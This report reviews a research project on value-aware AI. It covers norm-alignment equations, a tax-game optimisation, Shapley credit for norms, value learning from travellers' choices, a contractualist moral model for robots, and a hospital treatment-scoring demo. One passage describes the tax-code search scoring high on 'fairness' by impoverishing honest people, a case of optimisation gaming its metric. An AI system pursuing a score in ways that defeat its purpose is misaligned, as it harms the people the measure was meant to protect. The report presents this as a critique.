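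Under the strict equation, the progressive tax ranked first whenever one player always made the same move and the other varied. Under the selfish equation, it never came out ahead, and it ranked last for a player who always cooperated. The moderate equations mostly produced ties, but the progressive tax ranked first when the opponent always defected. When both players moved at random, the three norms tied under every equation. A norm's alignment with "equality" therefore depends on whose idea of equality is used. The researchers intended this, as their model always defines alignment relative to a person.

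A group needs a way to combine its members' preferences, and the order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose one flatmate scores a quiet evening 1 for rest and −1 for hospitality, while another scores it −1 and 1. If they each take the lower of their own two scores and then average the results, the evening gets −1, the worst possible score. If they first average their scores for each value and then take the lower average, it gets 0. Sierra and colleagues point out that simple averages avoid this problem, but they leave the choice of method to future work.

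### Searching for the best norms

*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) describes a program that searches for the norms that score highest, rather than scoring a given norm. The designer defines the system's possible states, writes norms with adjustable numbers in them, and writes an equation for each value. An optimisation program then tunes the numbers.

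They also changed the formula. A value is now a function f that gives each state a score from −1 to 1, and the alignment of a set of norms N is the expected score of the state in which the system ends up:

Algn(N, v) = average of f(final state) over the simulated paths

The earlier formula averages over every step, whereas this one uses only the final state. If a set of rules makes the flat miserable from January to November and pleasant in December, only December affects the score in a year-long simulation. For some values, the two formulas differ less than this example suggests. Under the strict equation for equality in the prisoner's dilemma, each step's score is the reduction in the gap between the players, so the intermediate gaps cancel out and only the first and last matter. Montes and Sierra mention the option of scoring every state along the way, but they chose the final state because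 they judge norms by their ultimate consequences.

Their demonstration is a tax game with 200 simulated people, whose initial wealth is random between 0 and 100. Ten of them always try to evade tax and the other 190 always pay. In each round the program ranks everyone by wealth, splits them into five equal groups, collects taxes into a common fund, adds 5% to the fund and pays it all out again. Four norms govern this:

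- The collection norm sets a tax rate on wealth for each of the five groups.
- The redistribution norm sets the share of the fund that each group receives.
- The detection norm sets the probability of catching an evader, up to a limit of 50%.
- The punishment norm sets the fine, which a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

Together the norms contain twelve adjustable numbers. The two values are equality and fairness. The equality score is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. Fairness means that evaders should suffer for evading, and its score is twice the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest group, minus 1. To score the two values together, the program multiplies their scores, with a correction so that two negative scores do not produce a positive one.

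Montes and Sierra searched for good tax codes with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates (here 100), combines the better ones to produce new candidates, and repeats. The program scored each tax code on 500 simulated runs of ten rounds each.

| Tax code | Score for equality | Score for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Best found for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
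| Best found for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Best found for the two multiplied | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Best found for the lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The search stopped once a candidate passed 0.9, so the scores of 0.95 and 0.93 may not be the highest possible. They are still large improvements on the starting state.

The tax code for equality sets rates of between 20% and 35% for every group and spreads the money fairly evenly. It almost eliminates differences in wealth, but most of the evaders end up as the richest people.

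The code for fairness takes 72% from the second-richest group and 66% from the richest, where evaders who escape detection end up. It gives the largest share of the fund, 42%, to the middle group, which has few evaders. The poorest group pays 1% and receives 2% of the fund, so neither evaders nor honest people can get out of it once they fall in. Many honest people end up in the lower half of the wealth range.

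Montes and Sierra call these results "very satisfactory", and they are as optimisation, but they look perverse if the aim is fairness. The equation measures only where the evaders finish, so the search could score well without sparing anyone else. This is a well-known danger of optimisation in AI, where a program can achieve a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. The flaw is easy to spot here because the equation is one line long and the researchers looked closely at what it produced. The code for the two values together does better, because it relies on a higher fine of 77% that falls only on evaders, and it keeps inequality under control.

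### The three calculators

The three calculators in VALAWAI's toolbox implement measures from this work.

The alignment calculator uses the formula based on final states. According to VALAWAI's *Alignment calculator*, the user has to supply a model of the system and an equation for the value. The component then runs the model, scores the final states with the equation and averages the scores. This is convenient for someone who already has a simulation of their hospital or online community, but for anyone else, building the simulation is most of the work.

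The Shapley calculator divides the credit for a good score among the norms. It uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for sharing out what a team has earned. Suppose norm a is "no guests after eleven", norm b is "no music after ten", and the flat's alignment with rest is 0 without either. Norm a alone yields 0.2, norm b alone yields 0.4, and together they yield 0.8. The calculation considers each order in which the flatmates could adopt them:

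1. If they adopt a first, a adds 0.2 and b then adds 0.6.
2. If they adopt b first, b adds 0.4 and a then adds 0.4.
3. The average contribution of a is 0.3, and that of b is 0.5. These add up to 0.8.

The norms are worth more together than apart, since banning guests does little for sleep while the flatmates are still playing music, and the Shapley value splits this bonus equally. For any number of norms, the contribution of norm i to a set N is:

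φ(i) = sum over every subset M of N without i of [ |M|! × (|N| − |M| − 1)! ÷ |N|! ] × [ Algn(M with i) − Algn(M) ]

The factor with the factorials is the proportion of possible orders in which exactly the norms in M come before i.

In the tax game, the tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 improvement in equality, and the fine for only 0.01. For fairness, redistribution contributes 0.45, about as much as detection (0.46) and the fine (0.42). This supports the suspicion that the fairness code works largely by moving money away from wherever evaders tend to be. For the two values together, the tax rates contribute 0.00, but they can still matter, because adding a norm to this tax code sometimes lowers the score, and gains and losses can cancel out. The published contributions for this case add up to 0.83, but Montes and Sierra give the total as 0.88, a difference too large to be due to rounding.

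The calculation has two practical problems. The number of subsets for each norm doubles with every norm added, rising from eight with four norms to more than 500,000 with twenty. The calculation also needs baseline settings that represent the removal of a norm. According to VALAWAI's *Shapley calculator*, these settings should stop the simulated world from changing at all. This is easy in the tax game, where no money moves if the tax rate is zero. But flatmates go on living in a flat whatever the house rules are, so they have no such baseline. Montes and Sierra admit that the requirement is demanding and offer no general method for meeting it.

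The compatibility calculator measures how well a set of norms serves several values at once. The degree of compatibility is the lowest of the norms' alignment scores with those values. Under the tax code for equality, equality and fairness are compatible only to degree −0.28. A search for the most compatible code reached 0.74, which the researchers concede is not much better than the 0.71 they got by multiplying the values.

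The documentation for VALAWAI's *Value compatibility calculator* reverses the definition of compatibility, using "at most" instead of "at least" and the highest score instead of the lowest. By that definition, the tax code that makes evaders rich would have a compatibility of 0.95. The error may be only in the documentation, but anyone who uses the component should check what it returns.

### What existed before the grant

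All three measures are older than VALAWAI, which began in October 2022. Sierra and colleagues presented their formula at a workshop in 2019. Montes and Sierra introduced the search for norms and the Shapley value of a norm in 2021, in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*. Their longer paper, with the results above, appeared in July 2022. Earlier Catalan, Spanish and European projects funded the work.

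VALAWAI can take credit for the taxonomy and for the useful engineering of turning the measures into components that others can download. Projects normally build on their members' earlier research. But the tax game is not a result of the grant, although Osman includes it in an overview of the group's work on value awareness.

### Judging actions, and other people's values

In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023), Marc Serramia and colleagues assess norms through judgements about actions. They define a value judgement function, which relates actions to values, and a norm promotion function, which expresses how far a norm promotes or demotes a value. Choosing norms then means finding the set with the highest value alignment. They note that researchers often use norm promotion functions without formalising them, and name the work of Sierra and colleagues as an exception.

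For the guest rule, this approach might start from how good or bad it is, in terms of hospitality, to turn a friend away at the door. That seems closer to how people argue about house rules than a simulation of the next ten weeks is. But somebody has to supply the judgements. Montes and Sierra had criticised Serramia's earlier work on this point, because it took the link between norms and values as an input "without further justification". This line of research also began before the grant. *Value-aligned norm selection*, Serramia Amoros's 2021 doctoral thesis, already offered quantitative and qualitative methods for choosing norms.

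Two other strands deal with disagreement. In the first, agents use theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, to assess a norm by another agent's value system as well as their own. The taxonomy's notation distinguishes the values a person holds from the values someone else believes they hold. A flatmate's assistant could work out that the guest rule fits its owner's values but not those of the sociable flatmate, and propose midnight as a compromise. Osman writes only that the method "could eventually help" agents to negotiate over norms. In the second, negotiating agents consider social values such as fairness and equality alongside their own gains. Osman's overview gives no figures for either strand.

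Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani, who are outside the consortium, address the same issue in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023). They criticize existing work for aligning norms with one value at a time and ignoring differences between agents. The first criticism is a little unfair to Montes and Sierra, who had already searched for norms that serve two values, though they combined the two into a single number. The second does apply to them, since none of the 200 people in their game had values of their own. The 2023 method treats each value as a separate objective, whether or not the values are compatible, and lets different groups of agents hold different values.

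### Learning value systems from choices

Everything so far assumes that people can state how much each value matters to them. People find this hard, so researchers have tried to infer it from what people choose.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used data on 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money, and comfort. They defined a more comfortable route as one with fewer changes and a shorter interval.

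The algorithm learns a scoring function for each value, which must agree with the researchers' definitions and is the same for everyone. It also sorts the travellers into groups and finds the weights on the three values that best fit each group's choices. It alternates between assigning people to the best-fitting group and adjusting the weights, with occasional random changes to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

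With a single group, the learned value system matched 80.7% of the choices and put almost all the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect that this resulted from a gap in their definition of comfort. In 28% of comparisons, neither route was better on both changes and interval, and the definition allowed the model to rank either one as more comfortable.

With three groups, the match rose to 84.5%. About 262 travellers cared mainly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about money. These groups fit well with facts the algorithm had not used. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that valued time, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the group that valued money, compared with 8%.

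The researchers also trained a neural network on the same choices without any reference to values. It matched 96.4% of them, about twelve percentage points more than the value-based model. But its scores were useless as measures of time, cost or comfort, since they agreed with the definitions in only about half of cases or fewer. Using explicit values therefore made the model less accurate here, but it also made the model one that people can read. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of a few simple values. This is a difficulty for value-aware AI, because the taxonomy's alignment score is that kind of sum.

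A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), tests the approach on sequences of decisions. The researchers simulated agents whose values they had set themselves, so they could check the program's answers. The program first learned what each value meant from thousands of comparisons between pairs of action sequences, then inferred from each agent's behaviour how much weight it gave each value.

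In one simulation, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (following good practice) against "proximity" (saving lives even at great personal risk). The program recovered the weights they gave these two values almost exactly, finding 0.201 and 0.800, for example, for a firefighter whose weights were 0.2 and 0.8. The learned value systems also predicted more than 99% of the firefighters' preferences between random pairs of action sequences.

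In the other simulation, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but sometimes got their values wrong. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads on this network also save fuel, so a driver who mainly wants efficiency chooses the same routes as one who also cares a little about sustainability.

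These tests were also easier than inferring weights from real people's behavior, because the researchers gave the program each agent's complete decision policy. An observer of real people sees only a sample of what they do.

VALAWAI funded neither paper. Both acknowledge support from VAE, a Spanish project on value-awareness engineering, and from other Spanish and regional grants. Most of the researchers who wrote them work at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid, which is not a VALAWAI partner. VAE and VALAWAI are closely related, however, and VAE also helped to fund the taxonomy.

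### What the numbers leave out

Sierra acknowledges that whoever writes the equation controls what the value means. A government that defined fairness as Montes and Sierra do could call a tax code 93% fair even if it impoverished honest people. The best reply is that anyone can read an explicit definition, such as the one for fairness in the tax game, and object to it, which is much harder when a value is encoded in the weights of a neural network. But this defence only works if the people affected can see the equation, understand it and get it changed. Learning the equation from data does not remove the problem. In the study of train travellers, the researchers still chose the three values and their definitions, and they list as a limitation that the learned scoring functions are difficult to interpret.

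Most of these models also judge norms only by their consequences. Suppose the flatmates could keep the flat quiet either by agreeing on a rule or by letting one of them secretly read the others' messages and cancel their parties. If both lead to the same quiet flat, the formula based on final states scores them equally. The designer could add privacy as another value, but has to think of it first. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy also allows a property to apply to an action itself, such as a ban on lying, but their worked examples do not use this option. The project's work on moral psychology offers a contractualist alternative, based on what the people affected could agree to.

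The examples are also small. The players in the prisoner's dilemma move at random. The taxpayers in the tax game either always pay or always cheat, even when the rate is 72%, whereas real people would hide their money, emigrate or vote the government out. Montes and Sierra deliberately left out such reactions to keep the focus on the search for norms, and they expect that including them would change which norms are best. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), which proposes a similar formalism, acknowledges that it also simplifies by assuming that every action has a single certain result and that preferences add up.

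Osman describes a more ambitious simulation that compares real kinds of policy. Experts sorted policies by whether they were aporophobic, meaning hostile to the poor, and in the simulation the aporophobic ones produced more inequality. This comparison is closer to a question a government might ask. The research still lacks a test of whether its predictions come true. A researcher could calculate the alignment of a new rule for an online community, let the community adopt it, and see whether its members behave as predicted and think the rule fair. Neither Sierra and colleagues nor Montes and Sierra ran such a test.

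### Explaining behaviour in terms of values

Osman calls explanation the underdeveloped part of value awareness. The overview supports this, as it has a section of results on identifying values and another on abiding by them, but none on explaining behaviour.

The mathematics provides some material for explanations. A program could use the taxonomy to report that the flat scores only 0.2 for fairness because the rent does not match the size of the rooms. It could use the Shapley values to report that the ban on music does more for rest than the ban on guests. Montes and Sierra compare this use of Shapley values to a common technique in explainable AI, which estimates how much each input contributes to a model's prediction.

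These would explain scores, but people usually want an explanation of a decision. Someone locked out by the household assistant wants to know why it kept the door shut, and a truthful answer depends on whether the assistant used the scores to decide. If it followed a fixed rule, and another component calculated afterwards that the rule is good for rest, then rest may be why the flatmates adopted the rule, but the assistant did not consider rest when it kept the door shut.

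Explaining other people's behaviour is harder still, as the Shanghai drivers show. The program predicted every route, but it would have given sustainability as part of the reason for the choice even if the driver cared nothing for it. More data of the same kind would not help, because on those roads the two sets of values lead to the same routes. The program would need data on the driver's choices where speed and fuel economy conflict, or the driver's own account of the reasons.

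## What model of human moral judgement did the project build?

In its grant text on CORDIS, the project promised two scientific foundations for the toolbox, the architecture for consciousness and a framework for moral decisions that would draw on psychology, social cognition and social brain science. For the second, the project produced the Contract-Based Model of Moral Cognition, in which an action is acceptable if the agent can justify it to the people it affects. The model is more a proposal for how machines should make moral decisions than a tested account of how humans make them.

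The Hospital del Mar Medical Research Institute (2022) named a neuroimaging group, led by Òscar Vilarroya, as its research team in the project when it announced the grant. The resulting work draws less on neuroscience than this might suggest. CORDIS describes the deliverable, "Integrative Model of Moral Cognition for AI", as a white paper that brings social psychology into the project, and the contract model takes its central idea from moral philosophy.

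### Contractualism

Contractualism is a family of theories that trace right and wrong to what people could agree on. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of the psychological research, names John Rawls, David Gauthier, Thomas Scanlon and Derek Parfit as its main contemporary proponents. In Scanlon's version, an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

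Much depends on what counts as a reasonable objection. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, take three conditions from Scanlon:

- The objection must be personal, meaning that it concerns the interests of someone affected. If the flatmates throw away good food and nobody is worse off, the waste alone is no objection.
- It must be individual. Ten people with mild complaints cannot add them up into one serious complaint.
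- It must be generic, so that anyone in the same position could raise it. "Whoever sleeps next to the living room needs quiet at night" qualifies, but "I can't stand your friend Marco" does not.

The review reports recent evidence that people use three kinds of contractualist reasoning: imagining the bargain that people would strike if they could negotiate, treating a shared activity as a joint commitment, and considering what would happen if everyone did the same. This evidence makes contractualism a sensible starting point for a model of moral judgement, but it isn't a test of the model that VALAWAI built.

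### The Contract-Based Model

In *Moral agents as relational systems*, Vidal, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) present the model as an alternative to utilitarian algorithms, which maximise benefit and minimise harm. They object that, as long as the majority gains, such algorithms ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed and people's concern for others. This is a little unfair. A program that sums benefits and harms will reject a rule that helps two people slightly and hurts a third badly, and its designer can count concern for others as a benefit. The complaint about distribution is stronger, because the total is the same whoever bears the losses.

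The model treats an AI system as a party to a social contract, with obligations towards humans. In outline, it handles a decision like this:

1. The system identifies the norms that a possible action would break.
2. It estimates how relevant each affected person considers those norms.
3. It uses the estimates to judge the action, and can justify its choice to the people concerned.
4. People give feedback, from which the system creates new norms and updates the relevance of existing ones for different social groups and types of relationship.

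Suppose the flatmates own a robot vacuum cleaner. One of them, a nurse, is asleep after a night shift, and another wants the hall clean for visitors arriving in an hour. Vacuuming now would break the norm against noise while someone sleeps, which matters a great deal to the nurse. Waiting would break the norm of keeping shared rooms tidy, which matters only moderately to the host. The robot waits and tells the host why. If the nurse later says the noise is no trouble, the robot gives the noise norm less relevance next time.

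The feedback step would fill a gap in the toolbox, where people set the values by hand. It also responds to a worry Steels (2024) raises in *Values, Norms and AI* about writing down values and norms. Values can outlive the conditions that justified them, and legislators deliberately leave laws partly ambiguous so that courts can adapt them. A system that keeps revising its norms has some of this flexibility, though people who give a lot of feedback could have more say than those who give none.

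For now, machines have obligations to humans, but not the reverse. Vidal and colleagues suggest that a later contract could also recognise AI systems as moral patients, meaning beings whose own interests count.

### A cleaning robot called Sweepy

In *Modelling Moral Decision-Making in a Contractualist Artificial Agent*, Dalmasso, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus (2025) turned the idea into a program. Their agent, a robotic cleaner named Sweepy, chooses its actions using predefined norms and user feedback. The norms govern interactions between pairs of agents, so Sweepy's obligations can differ from person to person. In simulations, Sweepy learned from feedback and adapted its behaviour across different scenarios.

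Dalmasso and colleagues argue that this approach supports autonomy and fairness better than utilitarian models or deontological ones, which rely on fixed duties. The simulations are good evidence that the learning works but weaker evidence of fairness, which depends on whether the people affected would accept Sweepy's reasons. The summary of results includes no comparison with human moral judgements. The closest is a separate experiment, *Does Contractualism Shape Trust and Perceived Agency in Social Robots?*, in which people rated contractualist agents as more trustworthy than utilitarian ones. This does not show whether the model would reach the same verdicts as a person.

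Learning from users also does not fully fit contractualism. Dalmasso and colleagues say that Sweepy aligns its behaviour with individual users' preferences, but a robot vacuum cleaner can affect people who never use it, such as a downstairs neighbour who hears it and cannot give it feedback. A contractualist agent would still have to consider the neighbour's likely objections.

### A secret cigarette

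VALAWAI also funded a paper in which Luis Marcos-Vidal, the lead researcher on the 2024 model, and colleagues take a different approach. Their new framework builds explicit arguments for and against an action and determines which prevail. It uses ASPIC+, an existing formal system in which arguments consist of premises and rules and can attack one another.

In their example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's partner is now talking to the assistant, which has to decide whether to disclose the information. The researchers consider only privacy and autonomy, and give each person a weight for how strongly the information bears on each value:

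| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The decision then proceeds in four steps:

1. The program discards every weight below a threshold, here 2. The partner's privacy drops out, and the other three weights remain as possible reasons.
2. It takes in the undisputed facts. The information belongs to the smoker, the partner would receive it, and the smoker has not consented.
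3. It applies rules that turn reasons into arguments. A person who owns sensitive information and is not its receiver has an argument against disclosure, unless that person has consented. A person who would receive the information has an argument for disclosure if it matters to their autonomy, because it would help them make better-informed choices. The smoker therefore has an argument against telling, and the partner has one in favour.
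4. It compares the weights behind the two arguments. The smoker's 3 beats the partner's 2, so the assistant keeps the secret.

If the smoker had consented, the exception would cancel the privacy argument and the assistant would tell the partner. If both weights were 3, each argument would defeat the other and the framework would give no verdict.

The program compares individual reasons and never adds them up, because Scanlon's theory does not allow people to pool their complaints. It also considers everyone's reasons in a single comparison, whereas an earlier system that Marcos-Vidal and colleagues build on accepts only the arguments that hold up from every person's point of view. They consider that approach too cautious for moral decisions. Their example is a self-driving car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint. Because the owner has a reason not to swerve,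 the earlier system might support neither option, although the pedestrian's reason is obviously much stronger.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues consider their framework more flexible than the earlier implementation because it relies on values instead of norms. But its results also depend heavily on rules. The smoker's autonomy passes the filter with a weight of 2, and has no effect only because the autonomy rule applies to receivers of information. The privacy rule forbids disclosure under certain conditions, so it is effectively a norm. The designers have to write these rules, and the framework can't discover a value they left out. Honesty is missing from the example, though it would matter if the partner asked directly whether the smoker had been smoking.

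The weights raise a harder problem because Scanlon's objections have to be generic, whereas the weights express how strongly a particular person feels. A partner who claimed a weight of 4 for autonomy would win the argument, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues concede that people could manipulate the result in this way. They expect that designers would usually assign the weights or the system would infer them from context. That makes cheating harder, but it lets the designer decide whose objection is stronger. The researchers also admit that the link between a higher weight and a reasonable rejection is still informal.

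The framework also has practical limits. It judges one action at a time, so it might approve ten small disclosures that together amount to a serious breach of privacy. It gives a single verdict, without any back-and-forth between the people concerned. Working out all possible arguments can take a great deal of computing, so the researchers suggest having a language model generate only the relevant ones. They worked through the cigarette example on paper and ran no experiment.

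### Justifying an act or scoring an outcome

VALAWAI's other approach, the alignment formula, scores a norm's outcomes against a value. The two approaches can give different results for the same house rule. Suppose the flatmates consider letting guests stay until two in the morning. Compared with the present rule, two of them would gain 0.6 each, and the third, who sleeps next to the living room and starts work at six, would lose 0.9.

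If the program averages these scores, the new rule gets (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.1, a small improvement, so the flatmates should adopt it. On the contractualist approach, the light sleeper's objection of 0.9 is stronger than anyone's reason in favour, so the light sleeper can reasonably reject the rule. If ten more people moved in who would each gain 0.6, the average would rise to 0.48, but on the contractualist approach the light sleeper could still reasonably reject the rule.

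A designer could remove this disagreement by scoring each rule by its worst-off person instead of the average, but other differences would remain. Suppose one flatmate keeps the flat quiet by secretly reading the others' messages. The snooping doesn't affect the formula's score, which is based only on final states. On the contractualist approach, the others have an objection based on privacy, even if they enjoy the quiet.

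Contractualism also takes more people into account. If the flatmates' assistant turned away a visitor for being foreign, the contract model would treat the visitor as an affected person with a strong objection, whereas Osman's definition considers only the flatmates' values. This model therefore comes closer than the rest of VALAWAI's work to the original promise of an AI that decides whether actions are morally acceptable. But it protects the visitor only if the designer includes visitors among the people whose objections the program considers.

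Because the framework bans adding up complaints, however, a hospital following it would spare one patient a pain of 3 rather than spare a thousand patients a pain of 2.9 each. Most people would probably help the thousand, as would a program that added up the benefits. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend their approach for homes, where a few people have to live with one another's decisions, and it seems well suited to them. It would be a poor guide to hospital budgets or tax codes, at least without some way of accounting for the number of people affected.

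### Did the model reach the toolbox?

In the *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the consortium lists the Contract-Based Model among six main results it expects. CORDIS also lists two releases of a "RGNW Toolbox and Moral Cognition Tools". None of the twenty components in the toolbox's documentation in April 2026 seems to implement the model, although the name "Moral Cognition Tools" suggests that it became software others can use. Sweepy is not among the components either. The closest are the treatment valuators and LLM Reflection, but their descriptions don't mention comparing different people's objections.

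The publication record is also thin. The Contract-Based Model is on the programme of VALE 2023, a workshop on value engineering, and Steels's introduction to the proceedings cites it as part of the volume. But Marcos-Vidal and colleagues cited it as a preprint in 2026, so a peer-reviewed version may never have appeared. The Sweepy paper was published in the proceedings of the 2024 workshop, and the argumentation framework is due to appear in the 2026 proceedings. Osman and Steels, both members of VALAWAI, edited the first two volumes of the proceedings. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues count the 2024 model and Sweepy as the only previous attempts to model contractualism for AI and implement it, so the project had no outside work to test its approach against.

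## Can the medical tool tell doctors which values a treatment serves?

When a doctor enters a treatment, VALAWAI's medical demonstration gives a score for each of the four bioethical principles. So far there is little reason to rely on those scores. The published equations are incomplete, justice has no equation, and the study that should supply the missing parts was still under way in December 2025.

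### Limits on treatment near the end of life

Hospital del Mar in Barcelona has more than 800 medical protocols, which specify who does what, when and how. The project chose the hospital's Therapeutic Intensity Level (NIT), which sets how far staff should go in treating a patient, as its test case. In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues trace the NIT to a working group that the hospital's Mortality Commission led in 2019 and 2020. The group adapted a scale from the Rogers Memorial Veterans Hospital to help with ethical conflicts between patients, families and staff. Doctors agree on a level with the patient or the patient's representative, and can update the information as care continues.

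| NIT level | Aim | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prolong survival | None |
| 2A | Long-term survival | No cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) |
| 2B | Long-term survival | No CPR, and only some intensive therapies |
| 3 | Intermediate care | No CPR or intensive care, but tests and non-invasive treatments remain possible |
| 4 | Control of symptoms | As level 3, and no further tests |
| 5 | Comfort and dignity | Comfort measures only |

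Checking an action against these levels is simple, but each level leaves many choices open, and the team designed the tool to help with those choices. VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols* sets out a plan in which a doctor enters the actions under consideration and learns which values each would uphold or break, and to what degree.

### Four principles that can conflict

The tool's main values come from the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979:

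- Beneficence means doing as much good for the patient as possible.
- Non-maleficence means doing no harm, or as little as possible.
- Autonomy means respecting the choices of patients who can decide for themselves, unless those choices clearly harm others.
- Justice means sharing benefits and burdens fairly and treating people without discrimination.

No principle automatically outranks the others. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, give the example of a seriously ill patient who needs immediate surgery. Beneficence favours the operation, but non-maleficence counts against it because surgery always carries some risk and causes short-term harm. The doctor has to weigh the two. If the risk is low and the benefit almost certain, beneficence should take priority, but it might not for a frailer patient with worse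 odds.

The hospital's doctors have also analysed real cases. In one, a 73-year-old with a complex chronic disease, high frailty and less than six months to live entered the hospital at NIT level 4. A doctor inserted an abdominal catheter to make the patient more comfortable, although the case record lists the procedure as not useful. The doctors who analysed the case judged that the catheter promoted autonomy and beneficence but demoted non-maleficence and justice. It also improved pain control and quality of life but reduced cost efficiency. The procedure was not in line with level 4, and the doctors concluded that the patient should have been at level 3.

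This case is the best argument for such a tool. A protocol check alone would only have flagged a violation. Adding the values shows that the doctor departed from the protocol for the patient's comfort, and one might then ask whether the level was wrong.

The project has given two accounts of what the tool should do. In their position paper on the medical work, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues stress that the tool makes no statements about right and wrong, and leaves doctors to decide how important each value is. In the plan for the product, the tool recommends some actions and advises against others. To do that, it would need a way to weigh the values against each other, which Beauchamp and Childress leave to judgement in each case.

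### One treatment, from entry to scores

Seven programs make up the demonstration: the MOV, which passes messages between the others, a web page for the doctor, a component that checks the NIT protocol, and one component for each principle. In VALAWAI's *Patient Treatment Planner Demonstration*, a treatment goes through these steps:

1. The doctor adds a patient and enters the patient's condition, including age, expected survival, frailty, discomfort and NIT level.
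2. The doctor selects one or more actions, such as CPR, and enters the condition in which the patient should be afterwards.
3. The NIT Protocol Manager compares each action with a file of rules and answers ALLOW, DENY or UNKNOWN. The last means that it lacks the information to decide.
4. The four value components each return a score from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral.
5. The web page displays the answer for each action, with a bar chart of the four scores underneath.

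In the example in VALAWAI's *NIT protocol manager*, the doctor proposes CPR for a patient under 20 at NIT level 1. The component returns ALLOW, which is correct because level 1 has no limits.

VALAWAI's *Patient Treatment UI* describes the web page as a proof of concept that is "not intended for actual clinical use". The patients are invented, partly because of privacy law. The page works as a demonstration of the architecture, because programs from three layers cooperate on one task and each can join while the others are running.

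A doctor would still find the feedback lacking in detail. The protocol check covers each action separately, but the value scores apply to the treatment as a whole. If a plan combines dialysis with a blood transfusion and gets −0.4 for non-maleficence, the doctor cannot tell which of the two is responsible. Each score arrives in a message with fields only for the treatment, the value and the number, so it can't include a reason. Under the product plan, the tool was supposed to tell doctors why an action is or isn't advisable.

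The meaning of DENY also fits badly with the project's aims. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want to help doctors decide when to follow a protocol and when to break it. But according to VALAWAI, a doctor must not carry out a denied action "under any circumstances". The catheter would presumably have been denied at level 4, so the doctor would have received a flat prohibition alongside a chart that might well have supported the procedure.

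The four scores also depend on what the doctor types in step 2. Judging by the equations below, a doctor who is too optimistic about an operation will get a high score for beneficence. The tool can show what follows from a doctor's prediction, but it can't check the prediction.

### An equation for benefit and harm

The researchers treat beneficence and non-maleficence as matters of consequences, so only the change in the patient's condition counts:

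Alignment = G( sum of g(before, after) over the relevant criteria )

Here g compares one criterion before and after the treatment, and G converts the total into a score. In the simplest version, g is the number before minus the number after, and G leaves the total unchanged. A drop then counts as an improvement, so every criterion needs a scale on which lower is better.

With three doctors from Hospital del Mar, the researchers drew up a list of 13 criteria that apply to patients whatever their illness. Several of these, such as age, cannot change as a result of treatment. The position paper marks survival, frailty, functional independence and comfort as criteria that can. Suppose each runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and a doctor enters the surgery case like this:

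| Criterion | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survival | 1 (under 12 months) | 0 (over 12 months) | +1 |
| Discomfort | 1 (high) | 0.5 (medium) | +0.5 |
| Frailty | 0.5 (moderate) | 0.5 (moderate) | 0 |
| Loss of independence | 0.25 (slight) | 0.5 (moderate) | −0.25 |

The changes add up to 1.25, which is off the interface's scale, so G would have to adjust the sum after all, for example by dividing it by the number of criteria. The score would then be 1.25 ÷ 4 = 0.31.

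That number can't be the score for both beneficence and non-maleficence. If the two principles used the same criteria and functions, they would always get the same score, and the conflict over surgery could never appear. One solution is to count only improvements towards beneficence and only losses towards non-maleficence. The operation would then get (1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.38 for beneficence and −0.25 ÷ 4 = −0.06 for non-maleficence, so the doctor would at least see that it has both a benefit and a harm to weigh.

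The researchers have not settled this. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues mention "clear equations" for the two principles in the introduction to their study design, but they describe something closer to a template. They later leave both g and G to be determined by clinicians' answers, and they list the 13 criteria for the two principles together without saying which principle each one belongs to.

A more serious problem is that the template itself compares the patient before and after treatment, whereas a doctor usually wants to compare the patient with and without it. In the CPR example from the documentation, the patient's expected condition afterwards is identical to the condition before, so the simplest version of the formula gives CPR a score of 0 for beneficence. Yet a patient who needs CPR and does not get it will die. A drug that slows a patient's decline would get a negative score, because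 the patient is still weaker at the end than at the start. People near the end of life often decline whatever anyone does, so this would distort a large share of their results. A straightforward remedy is to have the doctor also enter the condition expected without treatment.

The demonstration also leaves out risk. The surgery dilemma depends on how likely the operation is to go wrong, but the demonstration takes only a single expected condition as input. An operation that is certain to bring a modest improvement could look identical to one that usually brings the same improvement but sometimes kills the patient. To tell them apart, the program would need several possible outcomes with their probabilities.

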